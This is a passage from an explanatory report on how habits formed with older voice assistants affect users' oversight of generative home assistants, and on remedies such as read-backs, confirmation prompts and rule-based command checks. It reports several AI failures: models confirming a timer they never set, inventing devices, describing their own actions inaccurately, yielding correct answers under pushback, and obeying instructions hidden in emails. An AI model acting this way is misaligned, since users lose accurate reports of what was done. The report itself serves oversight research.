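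Expectations may also carry over in the other direction, from chatbots to speakers. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day might give a kitchen speaker a long request with three conditions and expect it to remember the answer tomorrow. On a command-based speaker, such a request would mostly fail. On a hybrid such as Gemini for Home, it might work for planning dinner but fail for controlling the lights.

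There is very little evidence for reverse carry-over. Most participants in *Exploring Anthropomorphism in Conversational Agents for Environmental Sustainability* (2025) used ChatGPT several times a day, and the few who owned a home assistant found it limited and awkward to set up. But Siri users were making similar complaints long before ChatGPT existed. If reverse carry-over is real, it complicates studies that correlate people's use of voice assistants with their expectations. A person may use Alexa only for timers because they now use ChatGPT for everything else. Their narrow use of Alexa would then be a result of their view of chatbots, not its cause.

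### Why mental models are hard to measure

People can't fully report their own mental models. In the medication study by Mathur and colleagues, participants complained that the speaker had no memory, yet they kept asking questions that required memory. An interviewer would have recorded that complaint, but an observer might have inferred that they believed the speaker could remember. Behaviour is ambiguous too, as the participants who restarted their tasks show.

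Researchers don't agree on a method either. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027) point out in their workshop proposal, *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, that some studies use interviews, others prediction tests, and others drawings or card sorting. These methods rest on different assumptions about what a mental model is, so their results are hard to compare. For example, Wang and colleagues' diagrams of who handles a hotel booking can't be measured on the same scale as the ratings in Vanderlyn's chatbot study.

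Sanchez and colleagues add that generative systems are opaque, adapt to their users and increasingly act for them. They give the example of a programmer who believes that an AI coding agent can't read the files listed in .gitignore, which tells Git, a program for tracking changes to code, what to leave out. The programmer may then unintentionally send confidential data to an outside company. This mistaken expectation seems to come from Git rather than from a voice assistant, since Git leaves those files out but the agent may still read them.

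The systems also change while researchers are studying them. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), a survey published in September, began by telling respondents that it was not asking about voice assistants like Alexa and Siri because they don't use the same underlying technology. That distinction was reasonable for most of the past decade, but it was wrong for anyone who already had Alexa+, and Apple released Siri AI also in September. A question about how often someone uses "Alexa" now covers two different designs. Vafa and colleagues expect people's assumptions about language models to shift as they understand the models better, and recommend collecting such data repeatedly.

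### An experiment that would isolate carry-over

A better test would give everyone the same generative assistant, with the same voice and speaker, and vary only its name. Researchers would introduce it to a random half of the participants as the new Alexa and to the rest as, say, Juniper. Each half would include people who have used command-based assistants for years and people who have hardly used them.

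All participants would do the same 12 household tasks, four of which would contain a harmless planted error: an invented date, an answer about the wrong region, a timer that the assistant confirms but never sets, and a shopping list for four guests instead of six. Participants could check anything they liked. The main outcome would be the share of errors they caught. The researchers would also count objections to correct answers, because someone who distrusts everything would catch all four errors without being able to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

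The invented figures below show the share of errors each group would catch if a single cause were at work.

| Cause of missed errors | Longtime users, "Alexa" | Longtime users, "Juniper" | Newcomers, "Alexa" | Newcomers, "Juniper" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The familiar name brings back old expectations | 40% | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Longtime users apply old expectations to any assistant | 40% | 40% | 55% | 55% |
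| Alexa's reputation affects everyone | 40% | 55% | 40% | 55% |
| People judge any talking machine like a person | 45% | 45% | 45% | 45% |

To test the first cause, the researchers would work out how much the new name helps longtime users and subtract how much it helps newcomers:

$$
(55 - 40) - (55 - 55) = 15 \text{ points}
$$

The same sum is zero in the other three rows. If each person faced only one planted error, the study would need about 350 people per group, or 1,400 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point effect. If each person faced four errors, and those who caught one were moderately more likely to catch the others, about 660 people would be enough, which is still more than the 450 Liu and colleagues analysed.

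Random assignment would isolate the effect of the name, but not the effect of experience with voice assistants. Longtime Alexa owners may differ from newcomers in age, income or use of ChatGPT, and statistical adjustment would only partly correct for that. A stronger study would recruit people who had never used a voice assistant, lend a command-based one to a random half of them for a month, and then give everybody the generative assistant. Finding no effect after a month wouldn't rule out an effect after ten years, but a clear effect would be hard to explain in any other way. Researchers who want to use Google Assistant for the loan will have to do so before Google retires it next year.

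## What ordinary users can oversee, and what helps them

Catching an error is only part of dealing with it. Oversight, meaning a user's ability to notice, question and correct or stop what a system does, takes three steps. The user has to notice that something may be wrong, judge whether it is, and intervene in time. If *n* is the chance of noticing an error, *j* the chance of then judging it correctly and *i* the chance of then putting it right, the chance of correcting the error is

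$$
P = n \times j \times i
$$

With invented values of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, a user would correct 36% of errors. A perfect undo button, which raises *i* to 1, would bring that to 40%. Raising *n* from 0.5 to 0.75 instead would bring it to 54%. Since generative assistants often fail silently, noticing is probably the weakest step for most people, and remedies that help only with later steps can't achieve much alone.

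### What a person at home can check

Noticing failures is the part of oversight most harmed by users' old expectation that an assistant will announce them. At home, users have no log to read and often no screen, but they can check whether the lamp is on or the music is playing. They can't check right away whether a fan will switch off in two hours.

To check on a delayed action such as a timer, it is probably better to ask "What timers are set?" than "Did you set the timer?" The model may answer the second question from the conversation, in which it has already said yes. The first is more likely to make it look up the current timers, though this isn't guaranteed. A phone app that lists timers and routines is better still.

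People used to voice assistants may expect an assistant to answer only when it has the right information, and a command to specify fully what it should do. Both expectations could make them worse at judging generative AI's answers. They can check an answer against something the assistant didn't write, such as the leaflet in a medicine packet. They can also ask what assumptions an answer depends on, such as which part of the UK a rule applies to. Asking "Are you sure?" is a poor test. Yao and colleagues found that models often drop a right answer when the user objects.

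The habits of repeating a request and saying "stop" are risky when users need to intervene. On the old Alexa, "stop" normally ended the one thing that was running. A generative assistant halfway through booking a holiday may already have paid for the flights, and "stop" might end only its speech. Users are safer naming what should be cancelled and then asking what is still booked. If money is involved, the travel company's confirmation is better evidence than the assistant's reply.

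All this advice is based on how the systems work. Nobody has shown that households following it catch more errors. Few people will question their speaker every time they set a timer.

### What EU law requires, and of whom

The European Union's AI Act requires much more demanding oversight, but from trained people overseeing high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. As *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) summarises Article 14, these overseers should understand what a system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust automated output too much. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, adds that they must be able to override or reverse the output and halt the system "in a safe state". For systems that identify people from biometric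 data, two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

The person in the kitchen has no training, no colleague to confirm anything and no defined safe state for a half-booked holiday.

The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. These dates come from an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. It did not change the wording of Article 14, but it allows the Commission to limit that article and others where product-safety law already gives equal protection.

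The same law makes it less likely that a home assistant will count as high-risk. AI used solely for convenience, user assistance or automation unrelated to safety is not a "safety component", unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A speaker that plays music and sets timers should therefore normally fall outside the high-risk rules. It is less clear whether one that controls the heating for a frail person does, because its failure could endanger that person's health.

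Two other parts of the Act sound more relevant to households:

- **AI literacy.** Article 4 used to require companies to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Since July 2026 they have had to "take measures to support" the development of that knowledge, without guaranteeing any particular level. The duty covers staff and others who operate AI on a company's behalf, not customers at home.
- **Disclosure.** Since 2 August 2026, chatbots and other interactive systems have had to tell users that they are dealing with AI and not a human, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains.

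Alexa's owners already knew they were talking to a machine, but they might not know that it is now a different kind of machine. A notice that says "AI" applies equally well to both kinds, so it doesn't show them the difference.

Awareness may not be enough even for professionals. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act, by focusing on providers, the companies that supply AI systems, does not adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance. This objection is stronger at home, where people talk to a speaker while cooking or half asleep.

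### An explanation that may have backfired

An obvious remedy is to explain how the system works. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues tested this with an AI writing assistant in *From Use to Oversight* (2026). They randomly assigned 48 people who knew little about such tools to two groups of 24. One group watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant, which gave them a functional model. The other watched a nine-minute video that also explained how the assistant worked, which gave them a structural model.

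Each person then had 15 minutes, or 20 if they asked, to write a cover letter for a customer service job. Pressing the Tab key brought up to five suggested continuations from GPT-3.5. The researchers had the model rewrite two of every five suggestions to contain one spelling or grammar mistake each. Participants could take a suggestion, ignore them all, edit anything, or type instructions such as "use positive language" into a separate box.

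The longer video taught people more. The structural group correctly answered an average of 6.1 out of seven questions about the assistant, compared with 5.2 for the functional group. Yet five of the 24 people in the structural group got the simplest question wrong, whether the assistant relied on AI. Rismani and colleagues suspect that these participants misread the question because it contained a "not".

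The researchers expected the structural group to write cleaner letters. Instead, its letters needed more corrections per word, according to the grammar checker Grammarly. The effect size was *d* = 0.67, where *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores:

$$
d = \frac{M_{\text{structural}} - M_{\text{functional}}}{SD}
$$

Psychologists usually call 0.5 a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. The paper describes the test as one-sided, which doesn't suit a result that went against the prediction. A two-sided test on the same figures gives a p-value of about 0.025, so the difference would still be significant.

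The table gives the main results for how people used the assistant. Effect sizes marked *r* come from rank-based tests, for which 0.3 is usually considered medium.

| Measure | Functional group | Structural group | Effect size | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted, per request | 65% | 69% | *d* = 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Share of the letter typed by the participant | 61% | 58% | *d* = 0.15 | 0.31 |
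| Amount deleted soon after accepting a suggestion, relative to accepted text | 17% | 18% | *r* = 0.02 | 0.87 |
| Accepted suggestions that contained an error | 15% | 23% | *r* = 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Flawed suggestions accepted per 100 words | 0.6 | 1.1 | *r* = 0.35 | 0.015 |
| Ease of use, from 1 to 5 | 3.9 | 4.4 | *d* = 0.60 | 0.02 |

The groups hardly differed on the first three rows, which measure control behaviour. They also didn't differ significantly in how often they asked for suggestions or gave instructions, or in the relevance, flow and tone of their letters, as rated by two of the researchers. But more of the suggestions the structural group accepted were bad, even though it didn't use the assistant more or edit its output less.

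Both groups were still selective. Two of every five suggestions contained errors, so about 40% of the suggestions someone accepted at random would have been flawed. Flawed suggestions made up 15% of those the functional group accepted and 23% of those the structural group accepted.

### How far to trust the result

Rismani and colleagues suggest that the explanation may have made the assistant seem competent and so led people to trust it too much, though their survey didn't ask about trust directly. The higher rating for ease of use is consistent with this, but it doesn't meet the stricter threshold of 0.01 that the researchers set because they were comparing five kinds of rating.

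The content of the video may have mattered too. It explained that the software filters the model's suggestions before showing them. The filter removed duplicates and blocked content, but a viewer could easily have assumed that it also removed bad writing.

The difference in native language between the groups is a simpler explanation. Two-thirds of the functional group were native English speakers, compared with 42% of the structural group. When the researchers took native language into account, neither measure of accepted errors differed significantly between the groups (p = 0.07 and p = 0.13). They report no such check for the main result, Grammarly's corrections, where it matters most because those corrections include mistakes people typed themselves. A group with more second-language writers might make more of these mistakes without trusting the assistant any more.

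A pilot study with eight people also pointed the other way. In it, 22% of the suggestions accepted by the functional group contained errors, compared with 11% for the structural group. The main study's sample size was based on that difference, an effect size of 0.83. Eight people are too few to establish much, but a reversal that large suggests that the main study's 48 may be too few as well. The safest conclusion is that a good explanation didn't improve oversight in this task, and it's still uncertain whether it made oversight worse.

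Planted spelling mistakes are a fair test of whether people read the suggestions they accept. Anyone who writes English regularly can spot most of them without looking anything up, and all the participants said they had noticed errors. If people accept these mistakes, they will probably also accept some that are harder to spot.

But the test provides little evidence about the other steps. A user who sees "manger" instead of "manager" can recognize the error at a glance and fix it with a few keystrokes. An invented date looks fine in the text, so the user needs another source to check it. If a fan will never switch off, nothing in the reply shows the problem. On a speaker, many spelling mistakes would be inaudible.

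Real language models also rarely misspell words, so someone who understood how they work would have good reason to check facts and pay less attention to spelling. In this experiment, that strategy would have counted as poor oversight. A better test of structural knowledge would plant errors that such knowledge helps predict, such as a confident but false answer about an obscure person.

### Showing how a search works

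An interface can also show users something about how it works with each answer, without a lesson beforehand. In *Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search*, Degachi, Kernan Freire and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people search for information with four versions of a GPT-4 chatbot. The tasks were to find a substitute for a recipe ingredient, explore an art movement, choose an email service and identify a mushroom. Participants thought aloud as they worked, and the researchers interviewed them before and after.

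All 16 participants already used generative chatbots for search, and most of those who gave their background worked in or studied design or computing. Even so, their understanding of how the chatbots worked was vague. Nearly all mentioned a large language model and data from the internet, but 11 were unclear about how the two were used to answer a question. Some said the program predicts the next word, then explained a particular answer as though the program had looked it up in a database.

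Six participants compared the chatbots to people, such as a junior assistant whose work needs checking or a salesman who oversells. More participants compared them to other technology, including digital assistants, rule-based chatbots and phone autocomplete. Older assistants were therefore one reference point among several. Degachi and colleagues don't report whether the participants who mentioned these assistants behaved differently from the others.

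The four versions revealed progressively more:

| Version | What appeared below the answer | Average satisfaction (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 5.00 |
| 2 | Links to sources | 4.60 |
| 3 | Links and the search query the system had used | 3.38 |
| 4 | Links, the query, and a yes-or-no label for whether the answer was in the sources | 4.33 |

People liked the links and often opened them to check an answer or read further. Many also noticed the search query, and some valued being able to run the same search themselves. But they learned little about the system from either. Only three people, who already knew more than the others, worked out from the links that the chatbot was searching the web. Some had seen chatbots invent links or add them afterwards, so they weren't sure what a link meant.

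The extra information seemed to make several people more critical. One found a link in the mushroom task that had nothing to do with mushrooms, and then wanted to check every source. Only one participant reported checking less carefully towards the end. These are encouraging signs that people notice problems, but the researchers didn't measure how many wrong answers they caught.

The satisfaction scores can't show that openness annoys people either. Everyone used the four versions in the same order, so tiredness or a run of bad answers could have lowered the later scores. Individual ratings also typically differed from the average by about two points, which makes differences of this size between versions unreliable with only 16 people.

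### Sources and stated uncertainty

The evidence for having a model state its uncertainty is better than for most other remedies, though it comes from written answers. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, wording that matched the model's confidence helped people notice and judge doubtful answers, but most people had no better answers to replace them with.

Degachi and colleagues cite two other studies of search tools. Spatharioti and colleagues found that highlighting the parts of an answer where the model had high or low confidence reduced over-reliance. Without highlighting, people had trouble noticing false information. Łajewska and colleagues tested answers that included sources, confidence scores and stated limitations. People found these answers more useful but had to work harder to read them.

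A smart speaker can say "I'm fairly sure about the museum's address, less so about the opening hours" instead of highlighting the uncertain phrase on a screen. This would suit people who learned to listen for a spoken refusal, because it is closer to what they expect than a small link on a screen. It works only if the assistant expresses more doubt about the answers that are more likely to be wrong, because users can't tell which answers to check if it hedges about everything.

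Some of Degachi's participants were annoyed when the chatbot refused to identify the mushroom and sent them to an expert, though others thought that was the right response. One participant said the chatbot had done "a spectacular job in like not killing me" but hadn't completed the task.

Sources help users most with judging an answer, because they can compare the two. Sources help less with noticing a problem, because a person who suspects nothing has little reason to open a link. The yes-or-no label in Degachi's fourth version compares an answer with its sources, so an answer copied faithfully from a bad website would pass. At home, the main obstacle is that a speaker without a screen has to read the source aloud or send it to a phone, and either takes effort that a person who is cooking may not make.

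### Reading back, asking permission and undoing

Before it acts, an assistant can read the details back to the user: "Fan on now, off at eleven. Shall I?" The old Alexa did something similar when a skill checked which Portland a person meant. Reading back is the most natural remedy for a smart speaker because it needs no screen, and it should work well for catching misheard numbers.

The read-back has to match what the software is about to do, but a language model's own description doesn't always do so. Hewitt had one model explain its response to each of 390 smart-home commands, and rated the explanations against the settings the model had written. About 78% were excellent, but 12, or 3%, were inaccurate. In one case the explanation described adjusting the humidifier when the model's command was for the air purifier. This was a small model running on a home computer, and commercial assistants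 may do much better. Still, it would be safer to generate the read-back from the tool call with a fixed template, as the old assistants did, than to let the model describe its own plan.

A read-back also lets users check only the details it includes. If the assistant says "A repairer will come on Tuesday at ten", the owner of the broken oven can object to the time, but not to the choice of firm or the call-out fee.

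Asking for approval too often can also give people good reason to stop listening to the requests, much as they click through cookie banners. Suppose a household gives an assistant 20 commands a day, and it gets 98% of them right. If it asks permission every time, the household will hear 140 prompts a week, and the right answer will be "yes" to 49 of every 50.

A rough calculation shows when a prompt is worth having. Let *p* be the chance that the planned action is wrong, *q* the chance that the user catches the mistake when asked, *s* the time the prompt takes and *L* the loss from the mistake, measured in time. The prompt pays off when

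$$
p\,q\,L > s, \quad \text{that is, when } L > \frac{s}{p\,q}
$$

With *p* = 0.02 and *q* = 0.5, a five-second prompt saves time on average only if the mistake would waste more than 500 seconds, or about eight minutes. Hardly any mistake with a lamp wastes that much time, but ordering the wrong flight certainly does. If habit reduces *q* to 0.1, the threshold rises to about 42 minutes. Unnecessary prompts about a lamp could therefore make the prompt about the flight less useful.

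This suggests asking for confirmation only for payments, messages, door locks and anything else that is hard to reverse. Google already requires users to confirm some sensitive actions, which also lets them stop an instruction hidden in an email or calendar invitation. The numbers above are invented, and the right threshold would depend on how quickly people stop listening to the prompts. A company could measure this by occasionally reading back a deliberately wrong detail in a harmless request.

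Undo spares people tiresome prompts because they use it only when something has gone wrong. It suits lights, timers, shopping lists and orders that haven't shipped. It can't unsend a message that someone has read, or reverse harm to the fish in the Alexa+ tester's tank. A short delay before an action takes effect, as some email programs offer, would make some irreversible actions reversible. But undo works only if the user notices the problem, so it is a poor defence against a fan that runs all night while its owner sleeps.

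### Fixed rules that check a model's commands

Software can catch some errors before they reach the user. In Hewitt's home assistant, a program called the gatekeeper checks each draft command from the language model against a list of every device in the home, its features and the values they accept. The heating, for instance, accepts 14 to 35 degrees Celsius in steps of half a degree. The program blocks anything that isn't on the list, and the same command always gets the same result.

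To test the system, Hewitt played it the recordings of 390 spoken commands. The gatekeeper intervened in 35 of them, or about 9%:

- In 16 cases the model chose a setting the device didn't have, such as "locked" for a window that could only be open or closed.
- In 12 it invented a feature of a real device.
- In five it gave a number outside the permitted range. One command asked for the air conditioning at 95.
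- In two it invented a device.

The rules caught these errors automatically, so users didn't have to notice them. But even after the checks, only 82% of the commands ended with the right result. Speech recognition caused some of the remaining errors. Others were presumably commands that the system could carry out but that weren't what the person wanted, and a list of permitted values can't catch those.

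An example from Hewitt's earlier tests, which didn't include the gatekeeper, shows the limit. The model responded to one user command with "Enabled security measures to guard the home". It had turned on a camera and locked the front door, but the command it issued left the garage door unlocked. A check of permitted values would not catch this, because "unlocked" is a valid setting for a lock.

Blocking a command can create a silent failure. In Hewitt's system, the speaker reads out the model's explanation, so unless the software replaces it after a block, an owner could hear that the window is locked when the gatekeeper has stopped the command. Hewitt also suggests correcting near misses automatically, for example by moving a number to the nearest permitted value. A request for 95 degrees would then become 35, and a user who heard only "done" would be worse off than one who heard a refusal.

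Hewitt tested the system with recordings rather than with people living in a home, so the results show which commands the rules blocked but not whether users were safer or happier. Someone also has to write the list for each home and keep it up to date. Even so, this remedy has the clearest evidence for device control, and users don't have to do anything.

### A new name or a choice to upgrade

Amazon moved some Prime members to Alexa+ automatically. A new name or an opt-in might have helped them realise that it was a different system, but the evidence for this is indirect. Wardle's participants kept separate expectations for Alexa and ChatGPT, and a one-sentence description changed what Khadpe's participants expected. Neither study tested whether a new name helps people catch errors.

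Someone whose assistant is newly named "Juniper" might wonder whether it can still set timers, but be just as likely to believe a birthday it made up. The benefit of the new name would also fade as the name became familiar.

Whoever accepts an opt-in has at least heard about the change, but that person is usually the account holder, and children, guests and grandparents use the same speaker. An opt-in could also attract mainly enthusiasts to the new system, while people who would gain a lot from speaking freely, such as those who struggled with fixed phrases, never switch. Giving everyone longer to go back by voice would resolve some of the complaints about lost functions, provided that the command always worked.

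Telling people about a change when it first matters may work better than announcing it once. The first time someone asks for a fan to run for two hours, the assistant could say that it can now handle this and explain how to check. Rismani and colleagues similarly recommend short explanations tied to particular outputs, arguing that a single lesson goes out of date as a system changes. They didn't test such explanations.

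### Teaching users or changing the product

People who favour teaching users can cite the music recommender study by Kulesza and colleagues, in which a 15-minute lesson improved people's understanding but days of use did not. Rismani and colleagues cite research on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead. Drivers who understood its logic were better able to override unsafe behaviour than those who knew only which buttons to press. In Degachi's study, the few people who understood what the links meant had known more to begin with. Manufacturers also cannot know whether the owner of a broken oven would prefer the cheapest repairer or the earliest appointment.

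Teaching is hard to rely on because it has to reach everybody who talks to the speaker, and reach them again after each major update. It also may not change what they do. The longer video in Rismani's study improved understanding but not oversight, and the videos in Chen and colleagues' experiments changed people's beliefs about language models but hardly affected how often they agreed with one. Cruise control is also easier to teach, because a driver can learn the situations in which it will fail, such as a sharp bend, whereas even experts can't list the questions a language model will get wrong.

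The alternative is to design the product so that untrained users can safely act on the expectations they already have. An assistant could make old habits harmless, as an extra press of CLEAR was on Norman's calculators. If people believe that "OK, two hours" means a timer exists, the software can wait to say it until the timer program confirms that the timer is set. If they expect "stop" to stop everything, it can cancel whatever is still pending and list what it couldn't cancel. The company can prevent these errors much more easily than users can, because it decides when to replace the old system and can test the new one on thousands of households.

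This approach also has drawbacks. Checks slow the assistant down, and strict rules block some reasonable requests. A product that prevents most visible errors may also lead people to trust it where it has no protection. Companies could blame users for approving an action, even when the companies knew nobody listened to the approval prompt.

How much users should have to check seems to depend on whether the assistant is acting or answering questions. For actions, the product should do most of the checking, because software can compare a tool call with a device list, a spending limit or the state of a timer more reliably than a tired person can. Open questions have no such reference to check against, so users have to do some of the judging themselves. They can do this without knowing how a language model works. It would probably help them more to know that a confident tone is weak evidence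 that an answer is right, and to have one or two places to check important answers, such as a pharmacist for a drug dose.
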